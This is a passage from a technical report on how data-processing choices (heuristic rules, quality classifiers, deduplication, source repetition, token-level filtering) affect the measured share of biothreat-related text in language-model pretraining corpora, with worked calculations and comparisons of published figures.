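The alphabetic rule is probably the main problem for mathematics and code. It is less likely to explain the loss of STEM pages, since most biology and much other science is ordinary prose. The limit on text length could matter more for those pages. If the limit of 10,000 is counted in characters, it allows about 1,600 words, which is shorter than most research papers. Developers implement the Gopher rules in different ways, so Reflection AI's version may not have included this limit.

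Some rules that Li and colleagues kept could also remove biology pages. One removes pages whose average word length is above 10 characters. An article with 1,000 five-letter words and one unbroken DNA sequence of 6,000 letters would fail, because its average is about 11. Other rules remove pages with too much repetition, such as those where more than 30% of lines are duplicates. A long table of test results might fail one of these.

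How the Gopher rules change the share of technical text also depends on how much other text they remove. Reflection AI doesn't report this, and figures from other corpora vary widely. Li and colleagues found that the standard rules would keep only 32.6% of their CuraWeb documents, while in Dolma the Gopher rules tagged just 15% of characters for removal. If technical pages keep 12% to 20% of their tokens, their share falls in both cases, because their retention relative to the whole corpus is between 0.37 and 0.61 using the CuraWeb figure and between 0.14 and 0.24 using the Dolma figure.

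The loss would probably be smaller in a typical corpus. Reflection AI extracted its text with software designed to preserve formulas and code, and a page with its formulas intact is more likely to fail a rule against symbols than the same page without them.

Developers can also reverse the effect by writing different rules for different subjects, as Reflection AI did for Beam. The table below follows its STEM pages through heuristic filtering and then quality classifiers. The totals exclude non-English pages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published token counts.

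| Stage | STEM tokens (trillions) | All tokens (trillions) | STEM share | Relative retention of STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After deduplication | 3.992 | 52.666 | 7.6% | |
| After heuristic rules | 3.376 | 19.504 | 17.3% | 2.6 |
| After quality classifiers | 2.291 | 9.743 | 23.5% | 1.5 |

The STEM share tripled, mostly because the heuristic rules removed only 15% of STEM tokens but 68% of tokens on ordinary English pages. Li and colleagues went further and exempted any page labelled as mathematics, STEM or code from the heuristic rules. Readers therefore can't tell whether a corpus's share of technical text went up or down just from knowing that it went through "heuristic filtering".

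### Health and science under two classifiers

The best evidence on the quality classifiers in common use comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which applied two of them to the same 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. The text had already been cleaned with heuristic rules and deduplicated. Every page was given one of 24 topic labels, such as health or politics, and one of 24 format labels, such as news article or product page. Small classifiers assigned these labels after being trained on 100,000 pages labelled by a large language model. On pages where the large model was confident, the small topic classifier gave the same label 93.5% of the time.

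Next, they scored the whole corpus with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers and, for each classifier, kept the top-scoring 30 billion tokens, about 15% of the text.

| Label | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (topic) | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
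| Knowledge article (format) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News article (format) | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The odds rule turns these shares into relative retention. For health text under the FineWeb-Edu classifier,

$$\frac{r_b}{r_o} = \frac{0.143/0.857}{0.065/0.935} \approx 2.4.$$

Calculating the individual retention rates leads to the same result. The filter keeps 15% of all tokens and raises health text's share from 6.5% to 14.3%, so it keeps $0.15 \times 14.3/6.5 = 33\%$ of health text and $0.15 \times 85.7/93.5 = 13.7\%$ of everything else, a ratio of about 2.4. Under the same classifier, the relative retention of science and technology is 4.4. Under DCLM's classifier, it is 2.1 for science and technology and 1.2 for health.

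If the FineWeb-Edu classifier treated biothreat pages like average health pages, filtering would raise their share from 0.10% to 0.22%. If it treated them like average science pages, their share would rise to 0.39%. With the DCLM classifier, the share would rise to 0.12% in the first case and 0.20% in the second. The DCLM figures matter more for *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues took their web pages from a corpus that had been filtered with that classifier.

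Labelling errors probably make these ratios too small. Sports pages that the topic classifier mislabels as health usually survive filtering at the rate for sports, which shrinks the measured difference between health and other topics.

Li and colleagues also found that FineWeb-Edu was high in science and health content. They labelled 50 million documents from each of five finished corpora, using their own set of 26 topics. FineWeb-Edu was 19.01% science and 17.59% health, while CuraWeb was 7.83% science and 9.11% health. Arts and entertainment dominated DCLM and Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from NVIDIA. In Dolma 3, the data behind Olmo 3, computing together with arts and entertainment made up 26.4%.

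These are shares of finished corpora, and the topic definitions differ from those of Wettig and colleagues. Even within CuraWeb, the science category covers 7.83% of documents, while a separate STEM label covers 33.58%, about four times as many, so the two labels can't be treated as equivalent.

### Why the filters disagree

The two classifiers raise the share of health text by such different amounts because they learned to rate different kinds of text as high quality. An earlier paper, *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024), used website creators' self-descriptions to measure which topics, regions and occupations quality filters amplify or suppress, as Wettig and colleagues note.

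Reflection AI compared both classifiers with its own quality judgements and found weak agreement. On a small set of pages that staff had marked as clearly good or bad, the DCLM classifier ranked a random good page above a random bad one about 65% of the time. The FineWeb-Edu classifier did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. FineWeb-Edu did better on about 100 other pages, where its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with a reference ranking and DCLM's had almost none.

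The first of these tests deliberately used hard cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, so it understates how well the classifiers do on ordinary pages. But a well-written page about a dangerous pathogen could easily be one of these hard cases, and the test results give little reason to expect the two classifiers to agree on it.

Developers usually choose the filter that produces the best benchmark scores, so the choice of benchmark also affects which topics end up in the corpus. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two benchmarks. For MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, the predicted mixture was 26.3% science and technology and 14.0% health. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it was 2.3% science and technology and 5.1% health. A developer who chooses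 a filter by its MMLU score will therefore tend to get a corpus with more biology, even unintentionally.

### What stable entropy can hide

Some measurements appear to show that filtering hardly changes the mix of topics. Li and colleagues tracked the topic entropy of CuraWeb, which measures how evenly documents are spread over topics. If topic $i$ has a share $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

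The entropy of a distribution over 26 topics is at most 4.70 bits, which it reaches when every topic has an equal share. Unfiltered Common Crawl scored 4.44 and FineWeb-Edu 3.73. CuraWeb stayed between 4.42 and 4.43 through its heuristic rules, first quality filter and two rounds of deduplication, and the researchers take this as evidence that these steps didn't suppress particular subjects.

Their own figures for STEM documents suggest more caution. Semantic deduplication (fourth row) removes pages that repeat much the same content in different words. The value filter removes pages that score low on knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning.

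| After this stage | Topic entropy (bits) | STEM share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rules | 4.419 | 19.74% |
| First quality filter | 4.428 | 20.38% |
| Near-copy removal | 4.427 | 25.11% |
| Semantic deduplication | 4.417 | 19.49% |
| Value filter | 4.330 | 30.46% |
| Final sampling | 4.295 | 33.58% |

The STEM share rose by almost a quarter between the second and third rows, while entropy changed by 0.001 bits. The share then fell below its starting point, and entropy changed by only 0.010 bits.

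Entropy can fail to reflect changes in the topic mix because it doesn't depend on which topic has which share. If health and shopping swapped shares, entropy would stay the same. The first quality filter in CuraWeb removed adult content, games, online communities and reference pages at well above the average rate, and entropy went up slightly.

A small topic barely affects entropy even when its share changes a great deal. Suppose virology had its own category, with a share $p$, and the other topics had an entropy of 4.42 bits among themselves. The total would be

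$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + 4.42\,(1-p).$$

If the virology share tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, the entropy would rise from 4.427 to 4.436 bits. That 0.009-bit increase is smaller than the 0.011-bit range across the first four rows of the table. If virology disappeared, the entropy would fall by 0.007 bits. In practice, virology has no category of its own, so if its share tripled and the share of other health pages fell by the same amount, the entropy would not change.

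### Why virology need not move with health

The rise in health text under the FineWeb-Edu classifier does not usefully limit how much virology's share of the corpus could rise or fall. Suppose that 1% of the health text in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, or 0.065% of the whole corpus, concerns virology. The classifier keeps a third of health text, and that third could include all the virology pages or none of them, so virology could make up anywhere from zero to 0.43% of the filtered corpus.

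Topic labels also split biology awkwardly. Wettig and colleagues put medicine and veterinary science under health, but biology and biotechnology under science and technology. A page on flu vaccination would probably count as health and a paper on viral proteins as science, and the two topics have quite different retention rates. Health also includes wellness, nutrition and mental health, which have little to do with pathogens and may account for much of the change.

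A topic label can predict more for some filters than for others. Wettig and colleagues tested this by training models of about a billion parameters on text with the same topic shares as the filtered corpora, but with pages chosen at random within each topic. They repeated the test with formats, and with topics and formats combined. The table gives the percentage of each filter's benchmark gain that these imitation corpora reproduced.

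| What the imitation copied | FineWeb-Edu: MMLU | FineWeb-Edu: nine-test average | DCLM: MMLU | DCLM: nine-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic shares | 55% | 29% | 41% | 9% |
| Format shares | 63% | 33% | 35% | 16% |
| Both | 73% | 84% | 56% | 35% |

Topic shares alone explain over half of FineWeb-Edu's gain on MMLU but less than a third of its average gain, and they explain very little of DCLM's average gain. The DCLM classifier seems to help mostly through its choice of pages within a topic and format. These percentages describe test scores, and some come from differences of a fraction of a point, so they are only a rough guide to which pages survive filtering. Still, they suggest that the share of health pages is a poorer guide to the amount of virology under DCLM than under FineWeb-Edu.

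A page's format could matter as much as its topic. Suppose a biology detector flags only news articles and academic writing, and each classifier keeps flagged text at the same rate as other text of the same format. If 80% of the flagged tokens are news, the FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the flagged share by 31%, while DCLM's lowers it by 29%. If 80% are academic writing, the flagged share triples under FineWeb-Edu and rises by 54% under DCLM. The same filter could therefore appear to make biology rarer when measured with one detector and more common when measured with another.

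Multiplying the topic and format effects doesn't give a better estimate. Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the share of science and technology by a factor of 3.9 and that of academic writing by 3.6, which would imply a factor of 14 for academic writing about science. But a filter that keeps 15% of the text can't raise any share by a factor of more than 6.7. The two effects must overlap, probably because the classifier scores some of the same features highly in both.

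Biology's share of a corpus may also move in the opposite direction from the share of science as a whole. Li and colleagues write that CuraWeb has a higher proportion of biological sciences than any of the four corpora they compared it with, including FineWeb-Edu, even though FineWeb-Edu's share of science as a whole is more than twice CuraWeb's. They give no percentages for biological sciences, and the claim is surprising enough to need checking. If it is correct, ranking the two corpora by their science share would put them in the wrong order for biology.

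Some quality filters also judge safety. CuraWeb's first quality filter removes pages that score too low for safety, and its scoring guide lists violence, drugs and "anti-human activity" among the reasons for the lowest score. The filter could therefore remove pages that promote a biological attack without removing much of the technical material that counts as proxy content.

A direct test would take fairly little work because Wettig and colleagues have released their annotated corpus and both classifiers are public. Running a biology detector on the 200 billion tokens and on the 30 billion that each classifier selects would show how much biothreat content each filter retains relative to the other. The topic and format labels would also show which kinds of flagged pages each filter removes.

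## Adding papers, books and reference works to web text

Many developers add text from other sources to their filtered web pages. Of these additions, academic papers are the most likely to raise the share of biothreat content. There is little evidence on how many papers concern dangerous pathogens. The most direct measurement covers biology preprints, and it used a very different detector from the ones O'Brien and colleagues ran on web text.

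### Dual-use research in biology preprints

Biologists often post papers on bioRxiv, a public server, before journals have reviewed them. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could also misuse to cause serious harm.

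The researchers first searched the text for a list of agent names, technical protocols and policy terms taken from US and international control frameworks. This kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria concern dual-use research, three concern pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five, which the researchers defined themselves, concern technical detail. The model scored each preprint three times, and the researchers flagged those that averaged 3 or more on any criterion.

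GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. The resulting 23.2% is not a share of bioRxiv, because all 1,000 had already matched the keyword list. Suppose that GPT-4.1 would flag the other 1,361 matches at the same rate, and would flag none of the preprints without a match. The share for the whole set is then

$$\frac{2{,}361}{52{,}713} \times 0.232 \approx 1.0\%.$$

The same calculation gives 0.5% for the dual-use criteria alone and 0.6% for the pandemic criteria alone. Only 13 of the 1,000 preprints reached the threshold in all three groups of criteria, which corresponds to about 0.06% of the whole set.

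Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random preprints that the keyword list had not matched. These averaged 0.020 across 17 criteria, or 0.34 points in total per preprint. A single score of 3 is enough to flag a preprint, so as many as 11% could in principle have reached the threshold. The true figure is probably far lower, but even 1% would nearly double the estimate for bioRxiv, to 2.0%.

The scores are not very stable. The researchers measured agreement between GPT-4.1's three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and only eight of the 17 criteria met the usual minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Changing the model made a larger difference. On preprints that matched the keyword list, the average score was 1.162 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers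 did no large check of the scores against human experts.

GPT-4.1's scoring standard was fairly loose. It could give a 3 when an experiment's design merely implied a concern, and one of the pandemic criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could spread widely among people, which can be true of ordinary outbreak research. The keyword list was narrow. It matched 4.5% of preprints from a biology-only server, while O'Brien and colleagues' list probably flagged well over a tenth of papers drawn from every academic field. Much of biology has nothing to do with pathogens, and a list of named agents will also miss a lot of general virology.

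### BioTIER's much narrower category

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous knowledge far more narrowly. It is a set of 542 questions that test whether language models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer harmless ones. Its highest-risk tier covers topics such as obtaining dangerous pathogens and getting around biosecurity measures, and the researchers recommend that developers remove this material from pretraining data. A second tier covers dual-use research that they would keep available to verified scientists.

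Marshall and colleagues write that only a "tiny fraction" of the tens of millions of biomedical research articles relates to methods that could pose a catastrophic risk. They illustrate this with a conceptual diagram but give no measured share, so the claim is a plausible expert judgement, not a prevalence estimate. The number of questions in each tier doesn't measure prevalence either. The highest-risk tier has 249 of the 542 questions because the test needs many dangerous ones, not because such knowledge is common.

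The 1.0% estimate for bioRxiv is consistent with only a tiny fraction of articles belonging in BioTIER's highest-risk tier, since most of what GPT-4.1 flagged would probably belong in the second tier or in neither. So few articles belong in the highest-risk tier that measuring their share would require a detector with an extremely low false-positive rate.

### Papers in open training mixtures

The Pile, released in 2020, lists its biomedical sources separately. Full articles from PubMed Central, a free archive, take up about 90 of its 825 gigabytes, and PubMed abstracts take up another 19. Together they are 13% of the dataset by size. The Pile weights both sources to appear twice for every pass over the web pages, which raises their share to about 17% of the training text.

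Newer mixtures are much larger and usually list papers from all fields together. Dolma's latest successor appears to be Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with its *Olmo 3* models in November 2025. Two sets of online notes on the Olmo 3 technical report, *Dolma 3* and *OLMo 3 Pretraining*, reproduce the report's breakdown of the corpus by source. The table compares this breakdown with Soldaini and colleagues' figures for the original Dolma, in billions of tokens, with shares of the whole corpus in brackets.

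| Source | Dolma | Dolma 3 pool | Dolma 3 training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2,479 (81%) | 8,140 (87%) | 4,510 (76%) |
| Academic papers and science PDFs | 70 (2.3%) | 972 (10.4%) | 805 (13.6%) |
| arXiv papers with LaTeX source | Not listed | 21.4 (0.2%) | 50.8 (0.9%) |
| Code | 411 (13%) | 137 (1.5%) | 409 (6.9%) |

Academic text's share of tokens is about six times as large in the Dolma 3 mix as in Dolma. Its share of documents rises less, from 0.9% of Dolma to about 2.6% of the web pages and PDFs in the Dolma 3 mix.

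These breakdowns don't separate biomedicine from physics or history. If a third of the academic text were biomedical (an invented figure), biomedical papers would make up 0.8% of Dolma's tokens and 4.5% of the Dolma 3 mix. If a detector flagged the same fraction of papers in both corpora, papers would then contribute about six times as much to measured prevalence in the Dolma 3 mix as in Dolma.

An auditor also has to choose the right version of Dolma 3. The pool is the cleaned text before the developers repeated some of it and chose the proportions for training. Ai2's download page, *Dolma 3 Pool*, warns that this is not the data its models trained on. The download contains only the web pages and science PDFs, with links to the other sources, so running a detector on those files would not measure prevalence in the full pool or the training mix.

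### Books and encyclopedias

O'Brien and colleagues' corpora have no separate source of books, and there may be no published biothreat-content share for books. The books in Dolma are 56,000 public-domain works from Project Gutenberg. Most predate modern virology, so they should contain little proxy content. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection used in The Pile, because it was central to lawsuits over copyrighted material. A mixture with recent microbiology textbooks could have a very different biothreat-content share from one with Victorian novels, even if both had the same number of tokens labelled "books".

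Chance matches, already a problem with long papers, would be far more common in books, which average about 107,000 tokens each in Dolma. Suppose words from a keyword list turn up by chance once every 50,000 tokens, and two matches are enough for a flag. If the matches are independent, about 63% of books would be flagged by chance, compared with less than 0.01% of web pages. The whole of each flagged book would then count as biothreat content, including chapters without a match. Splitting books into sections about as long as a web page would avoid most of this problem.

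Whether prevalence is measured by documents or by tokens matters more for books than for any other source. Books make up 0.001% of Dolma's documents and 0.2% of its tokens, so even if a detector flagged every book, measured prevalence would rise by at most 0.001 percentage points by documents and 0.2 points by tokens.

Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.14% of Dolma by either measure, because their articles are about as long as the corpus average. If a detector flagged 5% of them, they would contribute less than 0.01 percentage points to the flagged share of the whole corpus. Encyclopedias can matter more in a late training phase, when developers often give them much more weight.

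### A corpus built for biology

The share of biothreat content measured in general web text is almost no guide to the share in a corpus made for training biology models. In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built such a corpus, with 52.6 billion tokens drawn mostly from databases of small molecules, proteins, genomic sequences, cells and biological pathways. They turned database entries into written descriptions, added properties calculated with standard software, and wrote tasks with checkable answers. A single record can describe a protein's function, the compounds that bind to it and the pathways it belongs to.

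There is no reason to expect the share of biothreat content in TheBioCollection to be even roughly the 0.94% that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered web text, which would imply about 500 million tokens. The true share could be lower because many records describe molecules or human cells and have no connection with pathogens. But protein databases also cover pathogens, and records about them could be far more common here than on the web.

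Existing detectors might not work on this text either, because many of the records contain raw protein or DNA sequences. A keyword list would match an organism's name but couldn't be used to interpret the sequence that follows it. Long sequences also take up many tokens, so prevalence measured as a share of tokens could depend heavily on how the tokeniser splits them.

The denominator is also ambiguous. Seo and colleagues also trained on 7.01 million documents from PubMed, bioRxiv and medRxiv (a preprint server for medicine), which contain 54.0 billion tokens not included in the 52.6 billion. If a detector flagged 2% of this literature and nothing in the database records, the flagged share would be zero for the published corpus and about 1% for the corpus and literature combined. The model was also trained on general web text and science PDFs, and including those would change the share again.

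### Papers that arrive twice

Web crawls pick up papers from journals, university repositories and personal sites, so the "web" share of a mixture includes some scientific literature. If the mixture also has a separate source of papers, it will contain some of them twice unless the developers removed copies across sources, and that choice affects how much literature the web share includes.

In a hypothetical mixture of 1 billion web pages and 50 million papers, a detector flags 3 million of the web pages and 2.5 million of the papers. Ten million papers appear in both sources, and the detector flags 1 million of these in each source.

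| Treatment of the shared papers | Share of web pages | Share of paper source | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both copies | 0.30% | 5.0% | 0.52% |
| Delete the web copies | 0.20% | 5.0% | 0.43% |
| Delete the copies in the paper source | 0.30% | 3.8% | 0.43% |

The mixture's share of biothreat content is the same whichever copy of a paper the developers delete, but each source's share depends on that choice. If they delete the web copies and keep the ones in the papers collection, someone who compares the web part of this mixture with another web corpus could find a third less biothreat content for that reason alone.

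If developers removed the flagged documents only from the paper source, a million of those papers would still be on the web pages, because the two sources overlap. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by filtering every source.

Copies across sources are hard to find because they rarely match word for word. A preprint and its journal version may differ in wording, layout and references, so exact deduplication keeps both. Placeholder Labs, a small dataset publisher, combined peS2o papers, science PDFs from Dolma 3 and open textbooks into a pool of 41 million documents. It deletes exact copies but requires a further check before deleting documents matched by MinHash. These steps address overlap between academic collections, but finding copies on ordinary web pages would require a separate search.

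### Sources repeated during training

Measuring the prevalence of biothreat content on disk counts each file once, however many times the model trains on it. Prevalence in the text seen in training is the average across sources, weighted by each source's token count times the number of passes the model makes over it.

The table works through an invented case in which developers use their web pages once and their papers three times.

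| Source | Tokens on disk (billions) | Biothreat share | Passes | Tokens in training (billions) | Biothreat tokens in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900 | 0.30% | 1 | 900 | 2.7 |
| Papers | 100 | 5% | 3 | 300 | 15.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.77% | | 1,200 | 17.7 |

Biothreat text makes up 0.77% of the files but $17.7/1{,}200 = 1.48\%$ of the training text. Repeating the papers three times nearly doubles the share instead of tripling it, because the repeats also add to the total amount of text and some of the biothreat text comes from web pages, which are not repeated. The amount of distinct biothreat text stays at 7.7 billion tokens.

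Real mixtures have repeats of this size. In Dolma 3, the arXiv papers grew from 21.4 billion tokens in the pool to 50.8 billion in the training mix, an average of 2.4 passes. Code grew threefold. The science PDFs shrank by 17%, but their share of the mix rose because web text shrank much more.

The breakdown of Dolma 3 may mix the two ways of counting. Web pages average about 840 tokens in the pool but 1,430 in the mix, while the average for PDFs barely changes. The developers may have favoured longer pages, or they may have counted a repeated page once in the document column but every time in the token column. In the second case, dividing the number of flagged documents by the published number of documents would give a share of distinct pages, not of the pages seen in training.

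Repeating every source equally does not change the biothreat-content share. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, reports that OLMo 2's developers used one mixture for models of several sizes. The smaller models trained on 4 trillion tokens, or one pass, and the largest trained on 6 trillion, or about one and a half passes. Their biothreat-content shares should be nearly identical, but the largest model trained on about 50% more biothreat text, counting repeats.

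### Abstracts and full papers

A PubMed abstract and a 20-page article each count as one document, although the article may have more than 20 times as many tokens. Collections of papers contain very different proportions of abstracts and full articles, as their average document lengths suggest.

| Collection | Documents (millions) | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| peS2o in the *Deep Ignorance* annealing corpus | 31.1 | 368 |
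| Papers in Dolma | 38.8 | 1,800 |
| medRxiv papers used with TheBioCollection | 0.11 | 5,300 |
| PubMed papers used with TheBioCollection | 6.43 | 7,600 |
| Science PDFs in the Dolma 3 pool | 101 | 9,600 |
| bioRxiv papers used with TheBioCollection | 0.47 | 9,800 |

In a hypothetical collection of 800,000 abstracts of 300 tokens and 200,000 full papers of 8,000 tokens, suppose a detector flags 4% of the abstracts and 12% of the full papers. The flagged share is then 5.6% of documents and 11.0% of tokens. If the developers had collected only abstracts, both shares would be 4%, and with only full papers, both would be 12%. A figure like "5% of papers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of each paper the detector scanned.

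This also limits how well the bioRxiv estimate applies to training data. Sharma and colleagues read titles and abstracts, and they note that methods sections and supplements usually contain more detailed information. TheBioCollection's bioRxiv documents average 9,800 tokens, so they are mostly full papers. Applying the 1.0% estimate to them would assume that full papers are no more likely to be flagged than their abstracts, which is doubtful for any keyword-based detector.

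### Late phases rich in papers

Some developers increase the share of papers and similar text towards the end of training, using a mixture that can be too small to have much effect on the average for the whole run. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a compact model for classifying and comparing texts, gives a token budget for each of the model's three training stages. The table shows how much of each stage comes from educational and technical PDFs. The figures in the last column are hypothetical, calculated as if 5% of the PDF text and 0.30% of all other text were biothreat content.

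| Stage | Total tokens (billions) | From PDFs | Biothreat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 890 | 4.1% | 0.49% |
| Second | 80 | 14.4% | 0.98% |
| Third | 30 | 20.0% | 1.24% |
| Whole run | 1,000 | 5.4% | 0.55% |

The whole-run share is less than half the third stage's share. It is close to the first stage's share because that stage supplies 89% of the tokens.

Late phases can be smaller still. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, 100 billion for midtraining and about 50 billion for a final phase on long documents. If biothreat content made up 0.5% of the text outside midtraining, its share of the whole run would be 0.49% if the midtraining text contained none and 0.54% if it contained 3%. Both round to 0.5%, so readers might not be able to tell from a published whole-run figure whether the midtraining mixture had no biothreat content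 or six times the share found in the other phases.

The late phase can substantially affect what a model learns about biology. Seo and colleagues took a model that had not yet been annealed and trained one version on a mixture of web and scientific text, including the 54 billion tokens of biomedical literature. Its average score on their biology tests rose from 0.223 to 0.385. Adding TheBioCollection to the mixture raised the score to 0.499.

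Seo and colleagues attribute much of the first increase to the scientific text, but their comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the web text in the same phase. The tests also cover molecules, proteins, genes and cells rather than dangerous pathogens. The results are still a good reason to report the biothreat-content share and number of tokens for each training phase.

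## Which published figures can be compared, and how to convert between corpora

No two published figures for the share of biothreat content differ only in how the corpus was processed. When two figures differ in just one respect, it is always the detector, so comparing them can't show the effect of deduplication, language filtering or quality filtering. Shares from different corpora have to be converted before they can be compared, and most studies don't report the information needed to do that.

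### The published shares side by side

The table lists published shares for biological threats, and one each for medical and health text in a well-known web corpus. The medical share comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The health share comes from the CuraWeb team's topic labels. Only pairs that differ in a single column are directly comparable, and the last column marks them.

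| Row | Corpus | Stage | Languages | Deduplication | Detector and threshold | Unit | Share | Comparable with row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DCLM-Baseline, Zyphra's version | Quality-filtered web text | English | Before and after the quality filter | Keyword list | Documents | 8.42% | 2 |
| 2 | DCLM-Baseline, Zyphra's version | Quality-filtered web text | English | Before and after the quality filter | Keyword list, then classifier at 0.5 | Documents | 0.94% | 1 |
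| 3 | *Deep Ignorance* annealing corpus | Mixture of web pages, papers, instructions and reference text | Mostly English | Varies by source | Keyword list | Documents | 9.36% | 4, 5 |
| 4 | *Deep Ignorance* annealing corpus | Same mixture | Mostly English | Varies by source | Keyword list, then classifier at 0.0105 | Documents | 4.96% | 3, 5 |
| 5 | *Deep Ignorance* annealing corpus | Same mixture | Mostly English | Varies by source | Keyword list, then classifier at 0.5 | Documents | 2.02% | 3, 4 |
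| 6 | bioRxiv preprints, 2024 and 2025 | Titles and abstracts | English | Not applicable | Keyword list from control frameworks | Documents | 4.5% | 7 |
| 7 | bioRxiv preprints, 2024 and 2025 | Titles and abstracts | English | Not applicable | Same list, then a GPT-4.1 score of 3 or more | Documents | About 1.0% (extrapolated) | 6 |
| 8 | FineWeb-Edu | Quality-filtered web text | English | Within each snapshot | Classifier for medical text | Documents | 18% | 9 |
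| 9 | FineWeb-Edu | Quality-filtered web text | English | Within each snapshot | Topic label for health | Documents | 17.6% | 8 |

The 0.94% and 2.02% shares come from the same detector at the same threshold, but they aren't directly comparable because the two corpora differ in contents, processing stage and deduplication.

The two FineWeb-Edu figures are almost equal, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two detectors could flag quite different pages. Rathi and Radford count virology, immunology and clinical information as medical but exclude public health, epidemiology, mental illness and wellness, which a general health label would usually include. A report on the spread of an epidemic, for example, might count as health but not as medicine.

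A lower flagged share in a future study won't necessarily mean a cleaner corpus. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that they expect better filters to work at least as well while removing far less data. If they are right, the flagged share of the same web pages will fall as filters improve.

### Developers who filter without publishing a share

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared six detection methods and chose a small language model trained on labelled examples. At a threshold of 0.939, the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

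Chen and colleagues don't name a corpus or give the fraction removed in their post. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to keep the number of examples equal, so readers can't calculate the fraction from the dataset sizes. Even if the fraction were known, it would cover four kinds of weapon, so it wouldn't measure biothreat content alone.

A drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy can't be used in place of the share of documents a filter flags. O'Brien and colleagues trained two models with the same filter in pretraining and different filters in annealing, one removing 9.36% of the annealing documents and the other 4.96%. The models' average WMDP-Bio scores were 29.9% and 30.4%, even though one filter had flagged nearly twice as many documents as the other.

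OpenAI has published even less about the text it removes. In the *gpt-oss* model card, which covers two language models with public weights, OpenAI writes that it reused the pretraining filters from its earlier GPT-4o, with a particular focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, mainly on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card mentions safety classifiers in the data pipeline but, like the *gpt-oss* card, doesn't give the share of text removed.

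Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reduced several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two for gpt-oss. This figure gives the fraction kept but not the datasets' original share of the training text, so it can't be converted to a prevalence. Halving them would leave about 2% if they had started at 4%, and about 0.5% if they had started at 1%. The datasets also cover biology in general, and the figure doesn't include whatever the weapons filters removed.

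Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which hadn't had the same data reduction, and found no clear difference in biology scores. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the relevant text was in the reduced datasets. They may have held only a small part of it, or half of their data may have been enough to teach the subject.

Model reports from 2026 don't appear to have filled the gap. Even Reflection AI's report on Beam, which gives token counts by subject, has no separate figure for biology.

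### Token-level filtering

Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which gives "share by tokens" another meaning. They tested two versions. In one, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

Training the token classifier required labels for single tokens. These came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of an existing language model, in this case Gemma 2 9B, into thousands of features that people can often interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600 features found to relate to medicine. The label also extended to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, to catch whole phrases. A small classifier learned from these labels and processed the full corpus.

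Their separate document classifier marked 18% of FineWeb-Edu's documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the documents are of average length, the same text gives two shares:

$$\text{tokens in flagged documents} \approx 18\%, \qquad \text{medical tokens in those documents} \approx 0.18 \times 0.50 = 9\%.$$

Medical tokens must make up more than 9% of the whole corpus, because many documents that don't count as medical also contain some. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, so at least 59% of all documents contain medical tokens but don't count as medical.

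Rathi and Radford also mention filters that remove exactly 20% of all tokens. They chose that level to compare classifiers fairly, so it doesn't measure how much medical text the corpus contains.

Token-level shares may become more common because token filtering worked well in their tests. They estimated that an unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Developers who adopt token filtering will probably report the fraction of tokens removed. Readers can compare that fraction with a figure like 0.94% of documents only if the developer also reports how many documents contained those tokens.

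### Correcting for detector error

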